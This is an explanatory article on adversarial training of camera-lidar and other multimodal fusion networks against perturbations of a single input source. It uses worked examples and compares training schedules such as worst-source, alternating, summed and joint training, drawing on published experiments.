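# Adversarial training of fusion networks against attacks on a single input source

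## What is a single-source attack, and how does adversarial training respond to it?

A fusion network is a neural network that combines two or more input sources into one prediction. Self-driving cars use them to find other road users. A camera supplies colour and texture, lidar (a sensor that times reflected laser pulses) supplies a cloud of points with measured distances, and the network outputs a labelled box around each car, pedestrian or cyclist. Other fusion networks combine video with sound, or images with text. Engineers build them for accuracy and safety, expecting that one source can make up for a fault in another.

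An attacker who controls a single input source can often make a fusion network fail, even when the other sources are intact. For example, a small, carefully computed change to the camera image may make the network miss a truck that the lidar measured correctly. The usual remedy is adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked inputs and recomputes the attack as the network changes. With several sources, the trainer must also choose which source to attack, and training against camera attacks may not help against lidar attacks at all.

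### Where the sources meet

In a camera and lidar detector, a branch is the part that processes one source on its own. Its main component is usually an encoder, a network that turns the raw input into features, which are lists of numbers that later layers can use. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts fusion networks by where they combine the sources. Early fusion joins raw inputs or low-level features and processes them together. Mid-level fusion encodes each source separately and then merges the features, for instance by concatenation (placing the lists end to end). Late fusion keeps the sources separate until near the output, then combines predictions or high-level features.

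For camera and lidar, *MLF-4DRCNet* (2025) gives PointPainting as an example of early fusion, BEVFusion of middle fusion and SparseFusion of late fusion. According to the survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), PointPainting first uses an image network to score every pixel for object class. It then gives each lidar point the scores of the pixel that the point projects onto, and an ordinary lidar detector processes these "painted" points. BEVFusion converts both sources into features on a shared bird's-eye-view map. SparseFusion combines the outputs of separate detectors.

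Researchers define mid and late fusion differently. Zhou and colleagues use "late fusion" for a depth-estimation network that concatenates camera and radar features from separate encoders. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models Against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) treat concatenation as the standard form of mid fusion and reserve "late" for averaging the outputs of single-source models.

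Ordinary mid- and late-fusion networks both failed when Yang and colleagues attacked one of their sources. Late fusion is considered reliable because, as *DecoratingFusion* (2025) points out, each source yields its own prediction and the system can still run on one, but that reputation concerns sensors that stop working.

### The attack as a maximisation

Let $f$ be the network, $x_1, \dots, x_k$ its input sources and $y$ the correct answer. The loss $L$ is the number that training tries to make small; it grows as the prediction gets worse. Write $x_{-i}$ for all the sources except source $i$. A single-source attack on source $i$ is then

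$$\delta^{(i)} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon_i} L\big(f(x_i + \delta,\; x_{-i}),\, y\big).$$

This is Yang and colleagues' definition, with a subscript added to the perturbation budget $\epsilon_i$ because each source needs its own limit. The norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures the size of a change. With $p = \infty$, no single pixel may change by more than $\epsilon_i$, while $p = 2$ limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. For each source, the gap between the maximised loss averaged over the data and the loss on clean data indicates how sensitive the network is to that source.

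Yang and colleagues justify the restriction to one source on the grounds that sensors seldom fail together unless they are physically coupled. This argument fits faults better than attacks, since an attacker may well target two sensors. Still, an attacker limited to one source is weaker than one who has the same budget on that source and access to the others, so resistance to single-source attacks is a minimum requirement.

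For a deep network nobody can find the exact maximum at reasonable cost, and attack algorithms approximate it with gradients. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

$$x_i' = x_i + \epsilon_i\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_i} L\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_{x_i} L$ shows how the loss changes when each number in source $i$ increases slightly. FGSM keeps only the signs of the gradient and moves every number by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM is designed to be fast rather than to find the best possible perturbation, and that several smaller steps give a stronger attack.

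Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the multi-step form. From the current point $x_i^t$ it computes

$$x_i^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_i^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size and $\Pi$ moves the result back inside the budget whenever a step has left it. Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, examined how far the answer depends on the starting point. For each of five example images they ran PGD from 100,000 random starts and found final losses clustered closely together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence comes from small images, namely handwritten digits and the tiny photographs of the CIFAR10 dataset, so its extension to lidar points or sound is an assumption.

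### One step worked by hand

Suppose a linear classifier decides whether a car is present. Its inputs are three camera values between 0 and 1, (0.5, 0.4, 0.3), with weights (3, −2, 1), and two lidar lengths in metres, (1.5, 2.0), with weights (1, −0.5). The score is the weighted sum of these inputs minus 1, and a positive score means "car". In this example, a car is present.

The camera contributes 1.5 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.0 and the lidar 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5, so the score is 1.0 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. The logistic function converts this to a probability of about 62% for "car", and the logistic loss is 0.47.

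Now suppose an attacker perturbs only the camera input, with a budget of 0.1. When the object is a car, the loss rises as the score falls, so the gradient's signs are opposite to those of the weights, (−, +, −). FGSM changes the camera values to (0.4, 0.5, 0.2). The camera now contributes 1.2 − 1.0 + 0.2 = 0.4, and the score drops to −0.1. The probability falls to about 48%, the loss rises to 0.74, and the classifier outputs "no car" even though every lidar value is correct.

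The damage to the score is the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, or 0.1 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 0.6. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that FGSM is exact for a linear classifier like this one, meaning that no other change within the budget does more harm. Their formula also explains why tiny changes are enough in practice. If a source has $n$ values whose weights have average size $m$, the score can shift by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with $n$ while the change to each value stays small.

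### Training on the attacked inputs

Mądry and colleagues write adversarial training as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big].$$

$\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the data and $S$ for the set of perturbations the attacker may use. In single-source training, $S$ contains only changes to source $i$ within $\epsilon_i$. Each training step first holds the weights fixed and runs FGSM or PGD on a batch of examples, then holds the attacked examples fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them. The next training step runs the attack again from scratch, because a perturbation that worked against the old weights may not work against the new ones. With more attack steps, the result gets closer to the inner maximum, but training takes more computation.

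In the linear classifier, with camera budget $\epsilon_c$ and camera weights $w_c$, the worst camera attack subtracts $\epsilon_c \|w_c\|_1$ from the margin, where $\|w_c\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the camera weights. Training on camera attacks therefore shrinks these weights unless they contribute enough to correct predictions, but it does not penalize the lidar weights in this way.

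Adversarial training can have a large effect in deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM losses, and its error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The test used the same one-step attack as the training. Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD and reached more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits under the strongest attacks they tried, but only 46% on CIFAR10.

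A network whose loss stayed small for every perturbation in $S$ would be safe from every attack in $S$. Actual training does not guarantee this, because FGSM and PGD find perturbations that raise the loss without proving that no others raise it more. Even such a guarantee would not cover perturbations outside $S$, such as changes to the lidar input when $S$ contains only camera changes.

### Budgets in different units

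The classifier above also shows why budgets for two sources are hard to compare. If an attack on the lidar has a budget of 0.1, the same number as before, the score falls by 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15, to 0.35, and the car is still detected. This doesn't show that the lidar branch is more robust than the camera branch, because 0.1 means ten centimetres for the lidar and a tenth of the brightness range for the camera. If the lidar lengths were in decimetres, with weights a tenth as large, the classifier would be the same, but a budget of 0.1 would lower the score by only 0.015.

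In real experiments, too, the attack budgets for different sources can't be directly compared. For sentiment analysis of film reviews, Yang and colleagues let the attack change each value in the video frames by up to 8/256, change the audio features by up to 0.8, and replace one word per sentence. Because text can't be changed in small steps, they used a word-replacement attack on it instead of PGD. In their driving experiment, every source had a budget of 16/256, but one source was a photograph and the other two were depth maps, where changing a value changes a distance. A claim that one source is more vulnerable than another therefore holds only for the particular pair of budgets used.

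One response is to rescale. *Diverse via bounded Agreement* (2026) multiplies random noise by a scale specific to each source before comparing the effects. Another is to perturb the embedding, that is, the features an encoder has produced, and leave the raw input alone. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, set the budget for source $m$ to

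$$\epsilon_m = \lambda\, \|x_m\|_F,$$

where $x_m$ now denotes the features and $\|x_m\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the attacker may change any source's features by a tenth of their overall size. The method also covers inputs with no natural budget, such as a table of hospital records.

This solves the problem of units but leaves others. Equal relative changes to features may not be equally easy for an attacker to cause, and some may not correspond to any possible image or sound. An attack that starts after the encoder also does not measure how much the encoder magnifies a small change in the raw input. When Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed hidden layers whose values had no upper limit, the networks learned very large values that made the perturbation negligible. A budget proportional to feature size prevents this. Even so, Zhang and colleagues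 found that some sources were much easier to attack than others under the same $\lambda$.

### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is a network's accuracy on unperturbed inputs. Robust accuracy is its accuracy under a particular attack and perturbation budget, and the figure means little unless both are reported. A fusion network has a separate robust accuracy for attacks on each source.

Object detectors need a different score because a predicted box can be partly right. Evaluators divide the area that the predicted and true boxes share by the total area they cover together. They count the prediction as correct if this ratio, called intersection over union, passes a threshold. On KITTI, a driving dataset, Yang and colleagues required more than 0.7 for cars and more than 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. With a lower confidence cut-off, a detector finds more of the real objects (higher recall)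 but usually produces more false boxes (lower precision). Average precision summarises precision across recall levels.

Any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, since a better attack could lower it. Meaningful tests therefore use adaptive attacks, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as attacks built after the defence is complete, with knowledge of how it works and limited only by the agreed threat model. The paper also recommends running several attacks and scoring each image by the most harmful one. If a fusion network has a module that detects disagreement between sources, an adaptive attack must fool that module too.

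In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed that few defences had withstood such tests. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then broke thirteen published defences, most of which their inventors had already tested with adaptive attacks. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and must be tuned to each defence. Yang and colleagues evaluated their defence using ten-step PGD with full knowledge of how it worked. This meets the definition of an adaptive attack, though ten steps of a standard algorithm is a modest effort compared with the attacks of Tramèr and colleagues.

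### Noise and missing sources are easier cases

Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack. In the worked example, there are eight ways to move the three camera values up or down by 0.1, and only one flips the decision. Harmful directions become much rarer as the number of inputs grows. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that if the boundary between classes is nearly flat, random noise must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the worst-case perturbation to change the answer, where $d$ is the number of input values. For 10,000 pixels, it must be about 100 times as long. Training on noise therefore helps little. In two control runs by Goodfellow and colleagues, digit classifiers trained with random noise still had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% under FGSM.

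Noise on one source can reveal that a fusion network relies unevenly on its sources. In *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, Kim and Ghosh (2019) consider a linear model with two sources that share a piece of information. Suppose the shared piece should have a weight of 10 and each source's private piece a weight of 1. A model that takes 1 of the 10 from source one and 9 from source two makes no errors on clean data, so clean accuracy does not reveal the imbalance. But adding 0.1 to everything in source one moves the prediction by 0.2, while adding the same amount to everything in source two moves it by 1.0.

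Physical distortions that nobody has optimised against the network fall between random noise and worst-case attacks. Zhou and colleagues tested five camera–radar networks with eight camera distortions, including blur and an added lens, and three radar distortions, applied to one sensor at a time. The camera distortions did far more damage. This is good evidence that the networks rely on the camera, but it does not show that radar is safe from gradient-based attacks.

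A missing source is a separate problem. Detectors that fuse camera and lidar data on a bird's-eye-view map perform substantially worse when one sensor drops out, and *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) tries to fix this with a new fusion module. In image-and-text models, *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) links the drop not only to lost information but also to dependencies that form between the sources during training. As a result, a network trained on both does worse with text alone than the information in the text would explain.

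An attacked source can do more harm than a missing one because it gives the network false evidence. Yang and colleagues trained a kitchen-action recogniser on motion and sound only, without video frames, and it identified 21.9% of actions correctly. An ordinary network that used all three sources identified 30.2% when all were clean, but 0.0% when the video frames were altered by at most 8/256.

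## Which source should be attacked at each training step?

When a network has one input, adversarial training attacks that input at every step. With several sources, the trainer can attack the same one throughout, rotate through them, attack each separately and combine the losses, or attack them all at once. These options give five training schemes, which minimise different quantities and can produce networks with different weaknesses.

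### Five schemes in common notation

All five schemes use the usual loop of attacking a batch and then updating the weights $\theta$. They differ only in which sources they attack and in the training loss $\ell$. In the algorithms below, `attack(i)` runs FGSM or PGD on source $i$ within its budget $\epsilon_i$ while the other sources stay clean, and `x_i*` is the attacked input. There are $k$ sources, and $t$ counts the training steps from 1.

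```
PER-BRANCH  (source j, fixed before training)
    x_j* ← attack(j)
    ℓ ← L(f(x_j*, x_-j), y)

ALTERNATING
    i ← ((t − 1) mod k) + 1
    x_i* ← attack(i)
    ℓ ← L(f(x_i*, x_-i), y)

WORST-SOURCE
    for i = 1 to k:   x_i* ← attack(i);   ℓ_i ← L(f(x_i*, x_-i), y)
    ℓ ← max(ℓ_1, ..., ℓ_k)

SUMMED SINGLE-SOURCE
    for i = 1 to k:   x_i* ← attack(i);   ℓ_i ← L(f(x_i*, x_-i), y)
    ℓ ← ℓ_1 + ... + ℓ_k

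JOINT
    (x_1*, ..., x_k*) ← attack(all sources together)
    ℓ ← L(f(x_1*, ..., x_k*), y)
```

Per-branch training lowers the loss under attacks on source $j$ but does not check whether the network becomes more fragile to attacks on the other sources.

Alternating and summed training have the same goal. Alternating training makes one update for each source per cycle, so on average it lowers the mean of the $k$ single-source losses, which is their sum divided by $k$. It needs only one attack per update, whereas summed training needs $k$ to account for all the sources at once. But because each alternating update is based on an attack on one source, it may undo part of the previous update.

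A low sum can hide one bad source. Suppose one network has single-source losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.6, and another has 0.7 for all three. The first has the lower sum, 1.8 against 2.1, but an attacker who can choose the source would rather face it. Worst-source training favours the second network, because its objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i}\; \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon_i} L\big(f(x_i+\delta,\, x_{-i}),\, y\big)\Big].$$

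If this value is small, the loss is small under an attack on any one source. The drawback is that a source whose attacks rarely give the highest loss rarely influences the weights. The choice of source also depends on the attack budgets, so doubling the lidar budget could make lidar attacks give the highest loss even if the network stays the same.

In some systems, worst-source training might update on the same source almost every time. In the camera–radar networks that Zhou and colleagues tested, radar distortions had a smaller effect than camera distortions, so worst-source training with similar distortions would consist mostly of camera updates. They attribute the difference partly to the filtering and confidence weighting that such networks apply to sparse radar points. If an optimised radar attack could get past the filters, the network would have had little training against it.

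None of these four schemes attacks two sources simultaneously. Joint training does, but it never pairs an attacked source with clean ones, so it doesn't train the network to rely on the clean sources. A low joint loss would in principle be enough for robustness to single-source attacks, since an attacker with access to every source can choose to perturb only one. But the joint loss seldom gets that low, and even in a linear model, the best weights against joint attacks need not be the best against single-source attacks.

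### Two steps with camera, lidar and audio

Suppose that before training, the loss is 2.0 under a camera attack, 1.2 under a lidar attack, 0.5 under an audio attack and 3.0 under an attack on all three. Suppose also that each update cuts the losses it uses by a fifth and leaves the others unchanged. The first two steps then go as follows.

| Scheme | Step 1 | Step 2 | Camera, lidar and audio losses after step 2 |
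|---|---|---|---|
| Per-branch (lidar) | Attack lidar; update on 1.2 | Attack lidar; update on 0.96 | 2.0, 0.77, 0.5 |
| Alternating | Attack camera; update on 2.0 | Attack lidar; update on 1.2 | 1.6, 0.96, 0.5 |
| Worst-source | Attack each; update on camera, 2.0 | Attack each; update on camera, 1.6 | 1.28, 1.2, 0.5 |
| Summed | Attack each; update on 3.7 | Attack each; update on 2.96 | 1.28, 0.77, 0.32 |
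| Joint | Attack all together; update on 3.0 | Attack all together; update on 2.4 | Unknown; the joint loss is 1.92 |

Under worst-source training, the third update is again on the camera, whose loss drops to 1.02. Lidar is then the worst source, so it gets the fourth update. Audio gets its first update at step 12, compared with step 3 under alternating training.

Summed training looks best here only because the example assumes that one shared update helps each source as much as a separate update would. In a real network the gradients can conflict, so a change that improves robustness to camera attacks can reduce robustness to lidar attacks.

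### Origins in training on noise

Kim and Ghosh introduced worst-source and alternating training in 2019 as remedies for noisy sensors. They argued that a detector which tolerates camera noise but fails whenever the lidar is faulty cannot be trusted, because some conditions will defeat it every time. They therefore wanted a network that degrades about equally whichever source is corrupted. Their MAXSSN loss (for "maximum single source noise") is

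$$L_{\text{MAXSSN}} = \max_i\; L\big(f(x_i + \nu_i,\; x_{-i}),\, y\big),$$

where $\nu_i$ is random noise added to source $i$.

The three training algorithms tested differ in which sources they corrupt at each step. TRAINSSN minimises the MAXSSN loss directly. It runs the network once for each corrupted source and computes the weight gradient only for the source with the highest loss, so it doesn't need to store a gradient for every source. TRAINSSNALT skips the comparison and corrupts the sources in turn. TRAINASN corrupts all sources at once and is the random-noise counterpart of joint training.

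All three algorithms alternate corrupted and clean batches to preserve accuracy on clean data. With a camera and a lidar, TRAINSSNALT cycles through camera noise, a clean batch, lidar noise and another clean batch. With three sources, the cycle would take six steps and corrupt each source in only one of them. Yang and colleagues, who use summed single-source training, instead include the clean loss in every update, along with one attacked loss per source.

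TRAINSSN picks one source for a whole batch, which can be a poor fit for individual examples. Suppose a batch contains one night scene and one day scene. Camera noise gives a loss of 0.4 at night and 1.8 by day, while lidar noise gives 2.0 at night and 0.2 by day. The batch loss is 1.1 whichever source the trainer picks, but it would be 1.9 if each scene were attacked through its worst source. With either choice, one of the two scenes contributes little to the loss. Choosing the source separately for each example would avoid this and be closer to what an attacker would do.

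In an appendix, Kim and Ghosh replace the random noise with the most harmful perturbation in an allowed set, which turns their loss into the worst-source adversarial objective. They analyse this objective for a linear classifier but do not train a deep network with it.

### The noise experiment

Kim and Ghosh used AVOD, a 3D detector that proposes candidate boxes from the camera image and a bird's-eye-view map of the lidar points. They trained it to find cars in 3,712 KITTI frames and tested it on another 3,769. In one condition they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 191 for pixel values, which range from 0 to 255, and 0.15 metres for lidar coordinates. In the other, which they call downsampling, they kept 16 of the lidar's 64 lasers and deleted three of every four horizontal lines in the image.

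For each trained detector, they corrupted one source at a time, computed average precision for each case and reported the lower of the two scores. They evaluated every detector five times under Gaussian noise. The 95% confidence intervals, mostly less than one point either way, measure how much the scores vary with the noise drawn. The intervals don't measure how much the scores would change if the detector were retrained.

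The first results are for AVOD's original mean fusion, which averages the camera and lidar features. On KITTI's "easy" cars, the lower score was 47.41 without robust training. It rose to 61.53 with all-source noise, 71.65 with worst-source training and 71.66 with alternating training. On "moderate" cars, which are smaller or partly hidden, worst-source training clearly did best, with a score of 62.14, compared with 57.61 for alternating training, 52.72 for all-source noise and 41.84 without robust training.

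Worst-source training also produced the smallest difference in robustness between the two sources. On moderate cars, the gap between the camera-noise and lidar-noise scores was 22.42 points without robust training, 12.72 with all-source noise, 8.73 with alternating training and 3.42 with worst-source training.

The choice of scheme mattered much less when the detector only had to locate cars on a bird's-eye-view map. On that task, all three schemes scored between 78.37 and 79.56 for cars of moderate difficulty under noise, compared with 58.02 without robust training.

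On clean data, the easy 3D score hardly changed. It was 76.41 before robust training, 75.96 after training on all-source noise, 76.28 after worst-source training and 77.46 after alternating training. The moderate score fell from 72.74 to 66.68, 67.10 and 67.61 after the same three methods. Kim and Ghosh describe clean performance as preserved, which is fair for easy and hard cars but not for moderate ones, where the score fell by five or six points.

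With mean fusion, training on all-source noise did worse than the other two methods when both sources were noisy, although this is the test where it would be expected to do best. It scored 47.71 on moderate cars, against 55.41 for worst-source training and 56.24 for alternating training.

All of these corruptions were random, so the experiment does not show adversarial robustness. Even the worse of two random corruptions is far from the worst perturbation of either source.

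### The ranking changes with the fusion layer

Kim and Ghosh also designed a new fusion layer, the latent ensemble layer. Convolutional features consist of many channels, each a grid of numbers that records one learned pattern across the scene. Mean fusion averages each camera channel with the lidar channel of the same number, as if the two held matching information. In the latent ensemble layer, each output channel is a learned weighted sum of all the channels from both sources. A penalty pushes most of the weights towards zero, so each output draws on only a few channels and can preserve information specific to one source.

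The table gives the lower of the two single-source scores under Gaussian noise, first for easy cars and then for moderate ones. "Full" means training updated the whole network. "Fusion only" means the detector was first trained on clean data, and then only the fusion and prediction layers were updated.

| Fusion layer and training | No robust training | All-source noise | Worst-source | Alternating |
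|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, full | 47.41 / 41.84 | 61.53 / 52.72 | 71.65 / 62.14 | 71.66 / 57.61 |
| Mean, fusion only | 47.41 / 41.84 | 52.72 / 45.66 | 62.46 / 53.85 | 70.09 / 56.20 |
| Latent ensemble, full | 61.97 / 53.95 | 74.24 / 58.25 | 68.16 / 60.39 | 68.63 / 55.48 |
| Latent ensemble, fusion only | 61.97 / 53.95 | 68.08 / 57.28 | 67.98 / 55.61 | 62.76 / 52.14 |
| Concatenation, fusion only | 31.23 / 30.27 | 68.21 / 54.50 | 64.39 / 55.12 | 44.25 / 37.23 |

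Without robust training, the new layer raised the easy score under noise from 47.41 to 61.97. However, its clean score on moderate cars was 67.69, about five points below mean fusion. After full training with this layer, all-source noise gave the best easy score and worst-source training gave the best moderate score.

Worst-source training had a clearer advantage with downsampling, which they tested only with the latent ensemble layer. On easy cars, the lower score was 61.70 without robust training, 64.77 with alternating training, 65.74 with all-source corruption and 73.33 with worst-source training. On moderate cars, it was 53.34 with alternating training, 53.49 with all-source corruption and 57.85 with worst-source training.

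Full training gave a higher score under noise than fusion-only training in every comparison available in the table. For alternating training with mean fusion, the difference was small, and fusion-only training preserved more clean accuracy, with a clean moderate score of 71.99 against 67.61 after full training.

Alternating training did badly when only the fusion layers could change and the features were concatenated. Its easy score was 44.25, about 20 points below worst-source training. With the latent ensemble layer, fusion-only alternating training scored lower on moderate cars than no robust training. Kim and Ghosh suggest that concatenation mixes many channels without pressure towards sparse weights, so the optimiser needs stronger guidance than alternating training provides. They also suspect that alternating training did well elsewhere partly because there were only two sources. They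 tested neither explanation.

### Comparisons under real attacks

Few studies have compared these schemes under attacks optimised against the network. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) cites only one study in its paragraph on robust training for fusion models. That study, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020), compared per-branch with joint training on camera and lidar. Per-branch training often failed to improve robustness even to attacks on the source attacked during training, and joint training did much better. Because the study's per-branch training attacked the same source throughout, its failure is not evidence against alternating, worst-source or summed training.

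Yang and colleagues tested an alternating scheme under PGD, but they used a different fusion layer from the one in their summed scheme, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the schedule from that of the layer. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2024) pairs attacked images with clean text and attacked text with clean images. This resembles summed training, though its vision-language model matches images to text instead of fusing them into one prediction.

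Zhang and colleagues made the closest recent comparison. They used four one-step training methods to train a network to judge sentiment from video, text and audio in the CMU-MOSEI dataset. FGSM-RS starts each attack from a random perturbation, while the other three methods reuse information from earlier passes through the data. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent under a ten-step PGD attack that could change every source's features by up to half their overall size.

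| Training | FGSM-RS | FGSM-EP | FGSM-MEP | FGSM-PCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 55.76 | 63.77 | 63.79 | 61.73 |
| Per-branch, on video | 51.88 | 59.96 | 62.76 | 64.98 |
| Budget shifted towards vulnerable sources | 35.54 | 17.51 | 52.14 | 26.60 |
| Joint, with a penalty on the most vulnerable source | 62.63 | 66.79 | 65.15 | 63.45 |
| Joint, with a penalty on every source | 68.49 | 68.58 | 67.46 | 65.58 |

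For the per-branch row, the researchers attacked only video throughout training because it was the most vulnerable source in an undefended network. This differs from worst-source training, which would have switched to text if text had become the weakest source. Per-branch training did worse than joint training with three of the four methods, which is unsurprising because the test attacks all the sources.

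Shifting the budget between sources is closer to worst-source training. The trainer estimates each source's vulnerability by multiplying the size of its features by the size of the loss gradient with respect to them, then gives more vulnerable sources a larger share of the budget. This performed far worse than an even split. Zhang and colleagues say this is because changing budgets work badly with methods that reuse earlier perturbations. But they also say FGSM-RS does not reuse them, and it still lost 20 points. Something else must have contributed, perhaps too little training on the less vulnerable sources.

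The last two rows suggest that protecting all the sources works better than protecting only the weakest. The penalty discourages large loss gradients, which makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the features. With all four methods, applying it to every source beat applying it only to the currently most vulnerable one, by about 2 to 6 points. But these runs change only where the penalty is applied, not the joint attack used in training, and the table only covers attacks on all sources. A direct comparison of worst-source and summed training would have to vary the training attacks and measure robustness to attacks on each source separately.

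Researchers have studied how to choose the attack for each training step more directly in image classifiers that must withstand several types of attack. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) compares training on the most harmful attack type with picking a type at random. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) compares its own sampler with random choice, a fixed rotation and averaging over types. In these experiments, every attack changes the same image and passes through the same network. In a mid-fusion network, camera and lidar attacks enter through different encoders, so a schedule that works well for image classifiers may not work as well there.

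## When does training on attacks against all sources also protect against one?

Kim and Ghosh used a short calculation in a linear model to compare joint training with the single-source schemes, first for random noise and then, in an appendix, for attacks. They concluded that joint training protects against single-source attacks as well as worst-source training does, as long as the sources are roughly balanced. Their equations support a weaker conclusion, that the best network is one of many that joint training could produce, and some of the others are much more fragile.

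### One feature, two copies

The model is a general form of the earlier example in which two sources share a piece of information. Only source one carries $z_1$, only source two carries $z_2$, and both carry $z_3$. For a camera and a lidar, Kim and Ghosh suggest colour as $z_1$, depth as $z_2$, and any sign that an object is present as $z_3$. The correct answer is

$$y = \beta_1 z_1 + \beta_2 z_2 + \beta_3 z_3,$$

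and the fusion model predicts

$$f = (\beta_1 z_1 + g_1 z_3) + (\beta_2 z_2 + g_2 z_3), \qquad g_1 + g_2 = \beta_3.$$

The first bracket is source one's contribution and the second is source two's. Every split of $\beta_3$ into $g_1$ and $g_2$ gives the same correct prediction on clean data, but an attack on source one changes only that source's copy of $z_3$, so the damage depends on $g_1$. The $z$'s and weights can be vectors, but single numbers are enough for the examples below.

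### Random noise

Suppose the noise on each number is independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Noise on source one then causes an average squared error of $\sigma^2(\beta_1^2 + g_1^2)$, and noise on source two causes $\sigma^2(\beta_2^2 + g_2^2)$. Worst-source training minimises the larger of the two. Unless one private weight is too large for the shared weight to compensate, the best split makes the two errors equal:

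$$g_1 = \frac{\beta_3}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\beta_2^2 - \beta_1^2}{\beta_3^2}\right).$$

The formula in the paper's main text leaves out the factor $\beta_3$, but the appendix includes it. The source with the smaller private weight gets more of the shared weight.

With $\beta_1 = 1$, $\beta_2 = 2$ and $\beta_3 = 4$, the best split is 2.375 and 1.625, and noise on either source causes an error of $6.64\sigma^2$. Training with noise on both sources at once instead minimises the sum of the two errors, which is smallest only at an even split of 2 and 2. Noise on source two then causes an error of $8\sigma^2$. For random noise, the two schemes therefore produce different models unless the private weights are equally large.

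### The exposure of each source

For attacks, Kim and Ghosh use a classifier that outputs the sign of $f$, with the logistic loss and the same budget $\epsilon$ for every number in both sources. The damage to the margin is again $\epsilon$ times the sum of the attacked source's absolute weights. Call this sum the source's exposure:

$$E_1 = |\beta_1| + |g_1|, \qquad E_2 = |\beta_2| + |g_2|.$$

The clean margin is the same for every split, so worst-source training minimises the larger exposure. A joint attack lowers the margin by $\epsilon(E_1 + E_2)$, so joint training minimises $E_1 + E_2$. The table shows several splits for the same weights as before, $\beta_1 = 1$, $\beta_2 = 2$ and $\beta_3 = 4$.

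| $g_1$, $g_2$ | $E_1$ | $E_2$ | Larger exposure | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 2, 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 2.5, 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 4, 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 5, −1 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The best split is 2.5 and 1.5, with a worst exposure of 3.5. If the budget is 0.1, a single-source attack then lowers the margin by 0.35. With $g_1 = 0$, an attack on source two lowers it by 0.6, enough to flip the prediction for a scene with a clean margin of 0.5.

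Now let $\beta_2$ be 6 instead of 2. It is best to give all the shared weight to source one, which makes the exposures 5 and 6. An even split makes them 3 and 8. No split can reduce the worst exposure below 6, because source two's private weight alone is 6.

### Does balance make joint training equivalent?

Kim and Ghosh call the sources balanced when the difference between $|\beta_1|$ and $|\beta_2|$ is no larger than $|\beta_3|$. They write that training against attacks on all sources then gives the same worst single-source loss as worst-source training. The first example meets their condition, since the difference is 1 and $\beta_3$ is 4. But the sum is 7 for every split from $g_1 = 0$ to $g_1 = 4$, so all these splits are equally good for joint training. The split $g_1 = 0$ has a worst exposure of 6, while the optimum is 3.5.

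The error is in the last step of the appendix proof. In the balanced case, the two exposures must be equal at an optimum. Kim and Ghosh state this requirement and use it to compute the correct optimal value, half of $|\beta_1| + |\beta_2| + |\beta_3|$. But their final solution drops the requirement and allows $g_1 = \alpha\beta_3$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. These splits are exactly the solutions to joint training, so the two problems appear equivalent. Restoring the requirement leaves only $\alpha = 0.625$.

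If the shared part is a vector, each component $j$ has its own fraction $\alpha_j$, and the requirement becomes

$$\sum_j \alpha_j |\beta_{3,j}| = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|\beta_3\|_1 + \|\beta_2\|_1 - \|\beta_1\|_1\big).$$

Many splits can satisfy this equation, but most solutions to joint training still do not.

The unbalanced example behaves the same way. The sum is 11 for every split between 0 and 4, including the best one, while the worst exposure ranges from 6 to 10. Balance therefore affects only whether the best split leaves the two sources equally exposed, not whether joint training is sufficient.

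The solution that joint training reaches depends on the initial weights. The two copies of $z_3$ get identical gradient updates as long as their weights have the same sign, so the difference between $g_1$ and $g_2$ stays at its initial value, and a model that starts out relying more on one source will keep doing so. Training from equal weights leads to an even split, with a worst exposure of 4 instead of 3.5 in the first example and 8 instead of 6 in the second.

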